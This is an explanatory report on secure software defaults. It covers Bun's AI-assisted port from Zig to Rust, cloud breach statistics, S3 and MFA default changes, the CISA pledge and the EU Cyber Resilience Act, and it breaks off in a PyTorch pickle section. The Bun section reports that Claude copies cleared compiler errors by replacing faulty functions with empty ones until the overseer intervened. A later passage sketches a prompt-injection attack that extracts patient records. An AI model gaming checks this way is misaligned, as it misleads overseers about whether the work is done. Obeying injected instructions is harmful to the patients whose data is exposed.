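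Google expects to need fewer of these extra defences, which often slow programs down, as more of its code becomes memory-safe. Chromium's developers made its QR code generator 20 times faster by writing it in Rust and removing the sandbox that had isolated it from the rest of the browser. CrabbyAVIF is a reason to be careful about removing such defences, at least from components that contain unsafe code.

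In Android's case, unsafe Rust seems less dangerous than C. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the historical density for C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep thinks they contain fewer partly because most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, and partly because reviewers examine these blocks more closely.

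### Errors that Rust accepts

The Rust compiler would accept an appointment system that shows one patient's records to another, or one that pastes a search term straight into a database command. Neither flaw is a memory error, and over 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors. Rust's run-time checks stop a program when they find a problem, which is better than letting an attacker take it over but may still make a service unavailable.

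Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, shows how memory-safe code can still contain ordinary bugs. In May 2026 its developers moved it to Rust from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes several of the 19 known regressions that the move introduced, all since fixed. In one of them, a line in the Zig version added a file to a list and asserted that the result was as expected. The Rust version used `debug_assert!` for the same purpose, and the two lines looked almost identical. But Rust removes everything inside a `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive, including the instruction to add the file. The feature therefore worked when developers tested it in debug builds but failed for some users, and the compiler gave no error because the code was valid Rust.

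### The cost of migration

Switching a codebase to another language takes a lot of work. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and its founder, Sumner, says the team would never have ported them by hand. He estimated that doing so would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features.

Google argues that most projects don't need to port their old code. The benefit of a rewrite shrinks as code ages and people remove its flaws, so Google has focused on making Rust work smoothly alongside C++, partly through a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation. This approach makes sense for a project like Android that adds a lot of new code, but it helps much less where most of the risk is in code that nobody is extending. Sumner considered a gradual switch but rejected it because he would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages.

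Instead, he had Anthropic's Claude do the port in 11 days, from 3 to 14 May. He first worked with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Claude then made a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory, which Rust's compiler checks and Zig programmers track themselves. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 1,448 files, and two other copies reviewed each translation. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the copies then set about fixing. At one stage they began to remove errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject workarounds that needed a long justification. He merged the code once it passed Bun's existing tests on every platform, with more than a million individual checks and no test skipped.

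Sumner puts the cost of rewriting Bun in Rust at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model it had not yet released, so his account is far from neutral. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the figure doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests. He also pointed out in late July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release and that its bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting.

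Some of these doubts have since weakened. In July, Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and found that it was already running the Rust version of Bun. He also reported that Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August. The port evidently works well enough for many users.

It is less clear how much safer the Rust version is. In one of Sumner's tests, the old version of Bun used 6,745 MB of memory after packaging the same project 2,000 times, while the new one used 609 MB. Rust's automatic freeing of memory helped with leaks like this, but the team had also improved its tools for finding them. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) argues that teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them. Kelley created Zig, so he isn't neutral either, but Sumner himself says that other Zig projects don't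 have Bun's problems.

Kelley also asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of Rust that nobody has reviewed. Sumner says he read much of the code himself, though one person can't have checked all of it closely in that time. The tests are good evidence that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations they cover. The Rust compiler separately checks for memory errors, a check the Zig version never had. This partly answers Kelley, but only where the code has no faulty unsafe blocks.

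*Slopcoding at 90k GitHub stars* counted more than 13,000 unsafe blocks in Bun, spread over 56% of its files, compared with about 3,000 in 27% of the files of Deno, a similar program in Rust. Bun's unsafe blocks contain about 4% of its code, the same proportion as in Android, but many of them reproduce Zig's manual handling of memory. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a function that other code could call as if it were safe, but that could return a reference to freed memory. This is the same kind of error as in the clinic's list of patients. The compiler missed it because it relies on the programmer to make sure the code inside an unsafe block is safe.

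Rust's *Miri* tool can find such errors by running a program's tests and checking how the program uses memory. Within days of the merge, Bun's developers had begun running it on selected parts of the code and had fixed a serious error, according to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026). Miri can only detect errors in code that the tests execute, so it doesn't replace the compiler's guarantee.

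Sumner expects unsafe code to decrease as the team rewrites it in a more natural Rust style. A programmer in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objected that a traditional rewrite would have produced code in that style already, so the $165,000 covers only part of the job. That criticism is fair, but even a final cost several times higher might compare well with the cost of three engineers working for a year, and the team could keep releasing improvements while it finished the work.

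AI has therefore weakened the objection about cost, at least for projects like Bun, whose tests were written in TypeScript and so worked on the Rust version unchanged. If a project has few tests, or tests that depend on its old language, its developers would have to write new ones before they could trust a port like this, and those tests might cost more than the translation.

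## Cloud services and the evidence on misconfiguration

When a company rents computers and storage from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the provider supplies the underlying software, and the company decides who can log in, which files are public and which machines accept connections from the internet. Rust can't prevent mistakes in these settings, because even flawless software will publish a file that its owner has marked public. Security companies often claim that such misconfigurations cause most cloud breaches. If they are right, better defaults could prevent a large share of those breaches.

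Many people who make this claim rely on a figure from the research firm Gartner. In *Is the Cloud Secure?* (2019), Gartner wrote that through 2025, 99% of cloud security failures would be the customer's fault. This was a forecast for planners, and Gartner didn't derive it from a count of breaches. It also covered every kind of customer fault, including an employee reading his password to a stranger on the phone or a failure to install a patch. The forecast could therefore be nearly right even if misconfiguration caused only a small share of breaches.

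### How attackers got into Google Cloud

Google Cloud publishes better evidence about twice a year in reports on how attackers first got into its customers' systems. Its *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025) covers the first half of 2025. *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which came out in March 2026 and appears to be the latest edition, covers the second half. The last two columns of the table show the shares recalculated without software flaws.

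| How attackers got in | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half, without software flaws | Second half, without software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or absent credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% | 50% | 49% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21.0% | 31% | 38% |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% | 13% | 9% |
| Software flaws | 5.8% | 44.5% | – | – |
| Other | 5.8% | 2.5% | 6% | 4% |

The software flaws were in programs that customers ran on Google's computers, and most were known flaws they hadn't patched. Google Cloud compares the 44.5% with 2.9% in the first half of the year. But its earlier chart had two software categories of 2.9% each, so their combined share rose more than sevenfold rather than fifteenfold.

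Misconfiguration, as Google Cloud defines it, was not the leading cause of break-ins in either half of 2025. But Google Cloud counts a database with no password under credentials, and an administrator's page that anyone on the internet can open under exposed interfaces, though both are arguably misconfigured. Adding these two categories to misconfiguration gives 88% in the first half and 53% in the second. Some of the software cases may belong with them too, since Google Cloud says attackers exploited permissive firewall rules as well as unpatched programs. If a firewall lets the whole internet reach an unpatched program, both mistakes contribute to the break-in, but a chart like this records only one.

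### Mandiant's cases

The same 2026 edition contains figures from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that organisations hire to investigate breaches. In its cases from the second half of 2025, which involved several cloud platforms, misconfiguration accounted for 7%, software flaws for 2% and "identity" for 83%.

Identity is a very broad category here, including phishing by phone and email, stolen passwords, access through a trusted supplier, dishonest employees and malicious software packages. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers its investigations of all kinds, defines stolen credentials to include those that attackers find in databases or code repositories left open by accident. Someone who leaves a password in a public repository has made a configuration mistake, but an investigator who first sees the attacker logging in with it may well record a stolen credential. The boundary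 between the two categories is unclear, because Mandiant's 7% for misconfiguration also includes cases in which attackers took credentials from badly configured repositories.

The samples also differ. Google's figures cover its own platform, where many attackers automatically scan the internet for weak machines to mine cryptocurrency on. Mandiant's clients had breaches serious enough to call in investigators, and many of the cases involved online services such as Salesforce. Salesforce customers have no server to patch, but a caller can still talk their employees into revealing passwords. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 44.5% and 2% for software flaws.

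SecurityWeek reports that phone phishing accounted for 23% of Mandiant's cloud cases in 2025, third parties for 17%, stolen credentials for 16%, email phishing for 15%, insiders for 14% and exploits for 6%. That leaves at most 9% for everything else, including misconfiguration.

Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, found that most cloud compromises began with exposed or misconfigured endpoints. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that among organisations that had suffered a cloud breach, 31% cited excessive permissions, 27% inconsistent access controls and 27% weak identity hygiene. It calls all of these identity problems, but giving an account too many permissions is also a misconfiguration.

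The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that misconfiguration, in the narrow sense, causes most cloud breaches, though it does seem to cause a substantial minority of break-ins on Google's platform. The categories used to classify breaches are also a poor guide to how many of them better defaults could prevent. If an attacker logs in with a stolen password because nobody turned on multi-factor authentication, Mandiant will probably classify the breach as an identity problem, but having multi-factor authentication on by default might have stopped it.

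### A smaller share of a larger total

Misconfiguration's share of Google Cloud incidents fell from 29.4% to 21% in six months, but the number of incidents it caused may not have fallen. If misconfiguration caused about 29 of 100 incidents in the first half, and the total rose to 140 in the second, another 29 caused by misconfiguration would be about 21%.

Totals can grow that fast. According to Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike saw cloud-focused cybercrime rise by 171% in a year. CrowdStrike's customers aren't Google's, and the periods differ, so this figure can't replace the data missing from Google's figures. But if Google's total had grown by 171% between the two halves of 2025, the number of misconfiguration incidents would have almost doubled.

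Google doesn't publish the counts, but its percentages allow a guess. The first-half shares all fit a total of 34 incidents, with 10 due to misconfiguration and one in each of the four smallest categories. The second-half shares fit a total of 81, with 17 due to misconfiguration. Larger totals would also fit. If these counts are right, misconfiguration incidents rose by 70% while their share fell, and the fall in share is small enough to be due to chance. The increase in incidents due to software flaws, from two to 36, would be far too large to be due to chance.

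The share also depends on what Google looks for. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024) quotes an earlier edition in which misconfiguration "jumped to over 30%", largely because of a high volume of detections. In the second half of 2024 the share was 34%, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Issues Cloud Security Wake-Up Call as Threats Evolve* (2025). Better detection of a mistake can raise a company's figures even if its customers make the mistake no more often.

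### Did Google's defaults cause the shift?

Google Cloud suggests that attackers turned to software flaws "potentially due to" its secure-by-default strategy and stronger credential protection, which had closed the easier ways in. This explanation is plausible, since an attacker who can't guess a password may try something else. If it is right, the shift is also the kind of field evidence that CISA and its partners asked software makers to collect.

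The figures provide little support for Google's claim, however. If attacks on software flaws had surged and nothing else had changed, the shares of all the other categories would have shrunk in proportion, which is roughly what happened. Among the incidents that didn't involve software flaws, the share for credentials stayed at about half and the share for misconfiguration rose from 31% to 38%. Exposed interfaces became a smaller part of the remainder, but this may involve only four incidents in each period. Google could still be right if its defaults reduced credential and misconfiguration incidents at about the same rate, but it would have to publish the counts to show this.

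In August 2025, Mechler and Chuvakin of Google Cloud wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that problems with credentials and misconfiguration continued because of a lack of attention to security fundamentals. Commenting informally on the figures for late 2024, Chuvakin wrote in *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #11 Is Out!* that "secure by default" perhaps applied to new deployments and had no effect on what was already running. A default of that kind works gradually, as customers replace their old systems, but software flaws went from 5.8% to 44.5% in six months.

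Attackers had a more immediate reason to change their methods. In late 2025, researchers disclosed React2Shell, a critical flaw in a popular web framework. The flaw let attackers run their own code on the server, and within about 48 hours Google Cloud saw them using it to install cryptocurrency miners. A flaw like this can produce many incidents in a short time, whatever the provider's defaults.

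AI may also have helped attackers find and exploit flaws. Matt Saunders of the software company Adaptavist told Help Net Security, in *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* (2026), that AI-based attacks were a major contributor, though he also credited customers with better credential hygiene. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. But Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Chuvakin writes in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026) that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct instead".

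It is also unclear whether the shift extends beyond Google's platform. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (2026) reports that Darktrace, another security company, saw attackers continue to move from exploiting software flaws to compromising identities in the first half of 2026. A surge in attacks on a few widely used programs seems the most likely explanation for Google's figures, though better defaults may have contributed somewhat.

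A more direct way to judge a default is to look at what happened when a maker changed one.

### Amazon S3

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. A new bucket has always been private to its owner, so in one sense S3 was secure by default. But customers could give others access through a policy for the whole bucket or through access lists on the bucket or on individual files. An administrator could check one of these and miss another.

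Some options were also confusing. An access list could admit "authenticated users", which sounded like the customer's own staff but meant anyone with an Amazon Web Services account. In 2017, the security company UpGuard found that the publisher Dow Jones had exposed the details of millions of customers by choosing this option. Amazon's own developers had made a similar mistake with cURL. Also in 2017, UpGuard found a bucket belonging to the political data firm Deep Root Analytics that contained information on about 198 million American voters. Anyone who knew or guessed its address could download the files without a password.

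In 2018, Amazon added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any policy or access list that would make a bucket public. For several years, customers who created a bucket through Amazon's website got this protection automatically, but those who used a script had to turn it on themselves. Barr (2022) announced in *Heads-Up: Amazon S3 Security Changes Are Coming in April of 2023* that all new buckets would have it, however the customer created them. Amazon also turned off access lists by default. A customer can still publish files, but must first remove the block and then grant access, so one careless line of configuration no longer makes a bucket public.

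Amazon did not apply the change to existing buckets. This avoided breaking websites that relied on public files, but it did not protect buckets that someone had already made public by mistake.

Amazon doesn't appear to have published any measurement of the effect. Tenable (2025), which sells cloud security products, reported that 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage contained sensitive data. Exposure therefore continued after the change, but Tenable's figure covers cloud storage in general and counts exposed data whether or not anyone stole it. Comparing S3 buckets that customers created by script just before and just after April 2023 would be more informative.

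### Microsoft Power Apps

Microsoft's Power Apps lets people build simple websites and forms with little programming. In 2021, a health department might have used it to build a website, called a portal, where residents could book vaccinations. The portal needed to show the available times, and its builder could publish these as a data feed for other programs to read. If the table that held the times also held residents' names and phone numbers, the feed could include those too.

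A setting called table permissions controlled who could read the data, and it was off by default. A builder who turned on a feed and did nothing else made the data public. Microsoft's documentation warned about this, much as the Python manual warned that urllib didn't check certificates.

In *By Design* (2021), UpGuard reported that 47 organisations had exposed 38 million records through these portals, including contact-tracing data, vaccination appointments and some job applicants' Social Security numbers. The organisations included American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft itself. When UpGuard first reported the problem, Microsoft closed the case because the product was working as designed. This was narrowly correct, since the code had no flaw to patch. But Microsoft's own staff had made the same mistake, which shows that documentation was not enough to prevent it.

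Microsoft then turned table permissions on by default for new portals and released a tool that checked existing ones for public data. As Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted, a builder who forgets to set permissions now discovers the mistake the first time she tests the portal, because visitors can't see the list of times.

UpGuard's report didn't establish how many builders had set permissions correctly, so the failure rate under the old default is unknown. Many organisations closed their leaks after UpGuard contacted them, which makes it hard to tell how much the new default achieved by itself.

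### Multi-factor login at Microsoft and Snowflake

Microsoft has published more about the results of changing a login default. Organisations that used its cloud login service had been able to require multi-factor authentication for years, but Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2022) reported that only 22% of customers used strong authentication in December 2021.

In October 2019, Microsoft began turning on a set of protections called "security defaults" for new customers. These required administrators to use a second factor, asked other users for one when a login seemed risky, and blocked older login methods that didn't support one. Weinert (2022) reported in Microsoft's *Raising the Baseline Security for All Organizations in the World* that organisations with security defaults suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. Microsoft then began extending the protections to existing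 customers that had never changed their security settings, though administrators could still turn them off.

The 80% figure comes from comparing different groups of customers. Organisations that joined after 2019 and kept the defaults are probably smaller and simpler than the rest and may attract fewer attacks, which would make the protections look better than they are. But Microsoft's customers overall included many that already used a second factor, which would make the protections look worse. The true effect could be above or below 80%, but it is unlikely to have been small.

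*How Effective is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) supports this with data on individual accounts. It examined Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity and estimated that a second factor reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. The study isn't independent, because several of the researchers had access to the data as Microsoft employees. Its result also comes from a period when attackers could still choose among many accounts with no second factor. As more companies adopt one, attackers have more reason to find ways around it. In some of Mandiant's recent cases, attackers phoned a company's help desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for a reset of the second factor.

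In October 2024, Microsoft began requiring a second factor from anyone who signs in to the website for managing its cloud computers. This went further than a default, because customers could postpone the requirement but not refuse it.

Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, changed its default for multi-factor login after a series of thefts. Before 2024, each user had to enrol individually, and administrators had no simple way to require it. Mandiant's *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion* (2024) describes how one criminal group collected passwords that malware had stolen from people's computers, some as early as 2020, and tried them on Snowflake accounts. The group could log in and copy the data if the password still worked and the account had no second factor. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that might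 have been exposed. AT&T lost call and text records covering nearly all of its mobile customers.

The attackers hadn't broken into Snowflake's own systems, so in Gartner's terms this was the customers' fault. In July 2024, Snowflake nevertheless gave administrators a way to require a second factor, and from October it required one by default for human users in new accounts. Programs that log in automatically can't answer a prompt on a phone, so they need another method, such as a cryptographic key. In December, Snowflake announced that it would also phase out password-only logins for existing customers.

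Snowflake hasn't published a comparison like Microsoft's. Google Cloud describes further thefts from Snowflake customers' databases among Mandiant's cases from late 2025. One of the groups responsible was known for persuading help desks to reset passwords and second factors, but Google Cloud doesn't explain how the group got into these databases.

### How strongly defaults shape choices

Research on other decisions suggests how much a default can matter. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people in an online experiment to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. 42% chose to donate when the default was not to, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took a single click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

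Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 comparisons of this kind in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations, which in a simple case would raise the share of people who choose an option from half to about three-quarters. Results varied widely, and a few defaults had no effect or the opposite effect. Defaults tended to work better when people saw them as a recommendation, or as something they already had and would lose by switching.

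The average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a much larger set of studies of "nudges", which included defaults, reminders and other gentle measures, and the average effect almost disappeared. They didn't conclude that every nudge fails, and the evidence for defaults is better than for most other nudges. Few of these studies involved software developers, who may change settings more readily than the general public, or may be too rushed to look at them.

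People also stick with defaults that don't suit them. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Many more joined, but a large number kept the low contribution rate and cautious investment fund the company had picked, a combination few employees had previously chosen for themselves. Some of those who would have joined anyway probably saved less as a result.

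In *Do Users Change Their Settings?*, the usability researcher Spool (2011) recalled that fewer than 5% of the Microsoft Word users he surveyed had changed any settings. Word could save documents automatically, but the feature was off by default. Users told him they assumed Microsoft had a good reason for leaving it off. When he asked Microsoft, he learned that a programmer had simply filled the settings file with zeros, which meant off.

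## The CISA pledge and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

There were reasons for many weak security defaults, unlike Word's automatic saving, which was off because nobody had thought about it. Microsoft's cloud login service supported a second factor for years before the company turned it on for new customers, even though Microsoft certainly knew that setting was safer.

### Why makers ship weak defaults

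Suppose a company sells the appointment system to hundreds of clinics. If every new installation requires a second factor at login, some receptionists can't log in on the first morning and call the company for help, and a few clinics choose a competitor whose product worked immediately. If the system instead has one shared password printed in the manual, setup takes a minute. Two years later, an attacker tries that password on one clinic's system and copies its records. The clinic pays for the investigation, and its patients have to live with the leak. The company may lose some reputation if people learn that its product was involved. The safe default would have brought the company support calls and lost sales right away, whereas the harm from the shared password comes later and falls mainly on the clinic and its patients.

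Changing the default gets harder once the product has customers. Some clinics will have scripts that log in with only a password, and an update that requires a second factor will break those scripts. Amazon left existing S3 buckets unchanged to avoid this kind of damage.

Software companies have often reserved security features, such as detailed logs and single sign-on (one company login for many programs), for their more expensive editions. A company that includes these features in the basic edition gives up income from customers who would have paid more to get them.

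Competition might correct this if buyers could recognise a secure product, but a clinic can compare prices much more easily than default settings. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) names this lack of information as one of the two main problems it addresses, along with the products' low security.

### What the pledge asks for

CISA began with a voluntary pledge. According to ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program*, the agency announced it on 8 May 2024 with 68 signatories, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon Web Services and HP. The pledge covers business software, including cloud services, but not physical or consumer products. It has seven goals, and for each one CISA suggests evidence that a company could publish.

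| Goal | Example of evidence |
|---|---|
| More use of multi-factor authentication | Adoption over time, by type of user and type of second factor |
| Fewer default passwords | Number of products that still have them |
| Fewer flaws in at least one vulnerability class | Analysis of what caused the company's flaws over time |
| More customers installing security patches | Share of users on each version |
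| A policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws | The policy itself |
| Better public records of flaws | The type of error and the affected product, in every record |
| Evidence of intrusions for customers | Rules on which logs the company keeps, and for how long |

If Snowflake published the monthly share of its users with multi-factor authentication, anyone could see what changing its default had achieved.

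The CISA pledge is a weak commitment. Signatories promise a "good-faith effort" towards its goals over one year, and they choose which products to start with and which vulnerability class to work on. A company that makes measurable progress should document it publicly, but one that makes none is only encouraged to tell CISA what went wrong. The pledge isn't legally binding, and CISA doesn't verify what companies report.

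Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told ITPro that the pledge's strength was transparency, because customers would see which companies had taken the promised steps. This could make security a reason to choose a product, but only if companies publish comparable figures and customers look at them.

### What signatories reported

Six months into the pledge, 248 companies had signed. Jack Cable, who helped to run the programme, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that about 15 had published concrete reports, some with figures for the use of automatic updates or multi-factor authentication. He thought this exceeded expectations. CISA did not plan to remove companies that did nothing, since a public list of reports would show who had not published one. It also wanted an independent organisation to judge progress, so it would not have to assess the companies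 it was trying to bring together.

In mid-2025, that list, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, linked to reports from ten companies, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft and Snowflake. The first 68 signatories had completed their full year by then, but at least 58 of them were missing. The list was evidently incomplete, because Cable had already counted more than ten reports, and Google was absent although he had praised its work. But a customer who relied on the list, as Easterly had suggested, would have learned nothing about most of the signatories.

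The reports also don't establish that the pledge caused the improvements. Microsoft had been strengthening its login defaults since 2019, and Snowflake changed its own after criminals stole data from its customers. Cable said that the pledge was already having a significant impact across the internet and that it helped companies make gradual improvements faster. Some effect is plausible, particularly since about 150 people usually attended the monthly meetings where companies compared methods, but measuring it would require a comparison with similar companies that didn't sign.

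### The programme since 2025

Two leaders of CISA's secure-by-design work, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left in April 2025. Nextgov's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (2025) reports that their colleague Kirk Lawrence was preparing a "business case" to help technical staff persuade their executives. CISA evidently thought many executives still didn't see how secure products would benefit their companies.

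Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a security company's blog post, reported that the pledge had 367 signatories in June 2026. In July, CISA and four allied agencies published guidance on handling reports from outside researchers, one of the pledge's goals.

CISA had itself just had trouble with vulnerability disclosure. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that a researcher found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine emails about the leak went unanswered, and CISA learned of it only when a reporter called. CISA admitted that its reporting channels were poorly defined. An organisation can sincerely recommend a practice and still fail to set it up properly, so there is reason to be cautious about promises that nobody checks.

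In August 2026, CISA published a review of the flaws that attackers had exploited in the previous two fiscal years. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belonged to types that had ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common types met a 2007 standard for "unforgivable" mistakes. According to SC Media's *CISA urges software vendors to adopt secure by design practices*, the review attributes the flaws more to companies' culture and working methods than to technical difficulty.

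Help Net Security concludes that the voluntary pledges have underdelivered. The catalogue is a harsh test of a 2024 pledge, since attackers often exploit code written many years earlier, but there is little sign of rapid change. CISA now also urges customers to make security a condition of their contracts, for example by asking whether strong authentication is on by default, though a government department can insist on that more easily than a clinic can.

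### What the Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act makes secure defaults a legal duty. It covers connectable hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, with exceptions such as medical devices and cars, which have their own rules. Its first annex, which Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces, requires such products to "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration". A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a product tailored to that customer. Makers must also supply free security updates, normally for at least five years.

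The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to assess their products' risks, decide which of its requirements apply and explain in writing why any do not. It doesn't list the settings that count as secure; technical standards are meant to supply those details. The assessment must cover "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes what people are likely to do even if the maker never intended it. A company would therefore find it hard to justify shipping an open database by saying that the manual told customers to close it.

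These duties apply from 11 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. They generally cover products placed on the market from that date, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Older products can therefore keep their weak defaults, although a substantial modification may bring them under the new rules.

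One part of the Act, a reporting duty, has applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one later. The duty also covers products already on the market.

Fines for serious breaches of makers' duties can reach €15 million, or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €600 million. National authorities enforce the Act, so its effect will depend partly on how many products they examine.

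### What each can make a vendor do

The company with the shared password could sign the pledge, improve its handling of patches and keep the password, and at most it would face questions about it. From December 2027, an authority could fine it under the Cyber Resilience Act for selling the same product in the EU, wherever the company is based. CISA compares secure design with the seat belts and crumple zones that made cars safer from the 1960s. US law required carmakers to fit seat belts from 1968, so the comparison arguably favours legislation over pledges.

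The pledge has one advantage over the Act, which is that it asks companies to publish figures on what their customers do. The Act mostly requires documents that makers keep for the authorities, and makers don't have to publish the list of components in their software. An authority can check whether a default exists, but researchers may be unable to find out how many customers keep it.

Neither the CISA pledge nor the Cyber Resilience Act can make a customer leave a protection on. The Act expressly preserves some choices, such as the user's ability to turn off automatic updates. It also doesn't require automatic updates in products for industrial networks, where an unexpected update could interrupt operations.

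### Would the Act cover a free training library?

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that connects to a network, as post-training libraries normally do, if only to download models. But the software must also be supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which is a harder condition to meet. The European Union says that free and open-source software meets it only if its maker monetises the software. Regular releases don't make it commercial, and neither do contributions of money or code from companies that use it. A university group that publishes a library and earns nothing from it therefore has no duty under the Act to give it safe defaults.

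A company that gives away its library but sells related services, as Hugging Face does, is harder to classify. The supply can count as commercial if the company charges more for technical support than it costs to provide, or if it intends to monetise the software, for example by offering a platform through which it sells other services. The library has a good case for exemption if it works fully without the paid services, but probably not if it sends every training run to the company's paid computers.

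The European Commission published 80 pages of guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, partly to clarify when the Act covers open source software. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* (2026) reports that freely available software generally stays outside the Act if nobody markets it as part of a commercial activity. But Thomas Murray (2026) points out that the guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive answer.

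Even if the library isn't commercial, an organisation behind it may be an "open-source software steward". This is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. Many companies build on post-training libraries, so the organisation behind a popular one could well qualify. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) says they will have limited reporting obligations from December 2027, and authorities can't fine them for any breach.

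The Act can also affect a free library indirectly. A company that builds the library into a product it sells must check that the library doesn't compromise the product's security, report any vulnerability it finds in the library to the maintainers, and share any fix it has written. This could help the maintainers. But a company that only uses the library to train a model, and then ships the model without it, doesn't seem to have integrated the library as a component, so the duty to check components probably wouldn't apply. The Act also wouldn't normally treat a fine-tuning service that customers use only through a browser as a product.

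### Does "secure" include a model's behaviour?

Even if a company sells a training library in the EU, the Act's default rule probably doesn't cover a default setting that makes models more likely to give dangerous medical advice. The European Union defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and it describes security incidents in terms of the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. Bad advice from a model that nobody has attacked doesn't fit easily into either definition.

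The Cyber Resilience Act can cover a fault caused only by carelessness. Makers who report a severe incident must say whether they suspect a malicious or unlawful cause, which implies that some incidents will have no such cause. Whether the Act applies depends more on the kind of harm, because it leaves safety risks unrelated to cybersecurity to other EU laws, including the general rules on product safety.

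The Cyber Resilience Act mentions the behaviour of AI systems in one place. For systems that the EU's separate AI Act classifies as high-risk, makers must consider attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how the system behaves, including by tampering with its training data. That wording doesn't cover a system's own developer forgetting a KL penalty. The Cyber Resilience Act also leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements in place as separate obligations, so meeting its cybersecurity rules doesn't prove that a model behaves well.

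The boundary is less clear when careless training makes an attack easier. If fine-tuning makes a clinic's AI assistant less resistant to hostile instructions, an attacker could send a message that gets it to reveal patients' records. This would breach confidentiality through a weakness in the product, so the Act could plausibly apply to the company that sold the assistant. The Act probably wouldn't apply if the same fine-tuning only made the assistant flatter patients or give them worse advice.

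## PyTorch's change to how model files are loaded

In January 2025, the maintainers of PyTorch, the library most developers use to build and train AI models, changed how it opens saved models by default. Unlike Amazon's change to S3, which exempted existing buckets, this one affected existing programs, some of which stopped with an error as soon as their owners upgraded. The owners' responses are useful evidence on whether machine-learning developers will accept a safer default that breaks their code.

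### Why opening a file can run code

A trained model is mostly a large collection of numbers, called weights. Developers who share a model save it to a file, and PyTorch users have generally done this with pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. Pickle can store almost anything a Python program can create, because a pickle file is really a short program for rebuilding the saved object. Python carries out the instructions when someone opens the file, and an instruction can import a function and call it. For example, a programmer could define this class:

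```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
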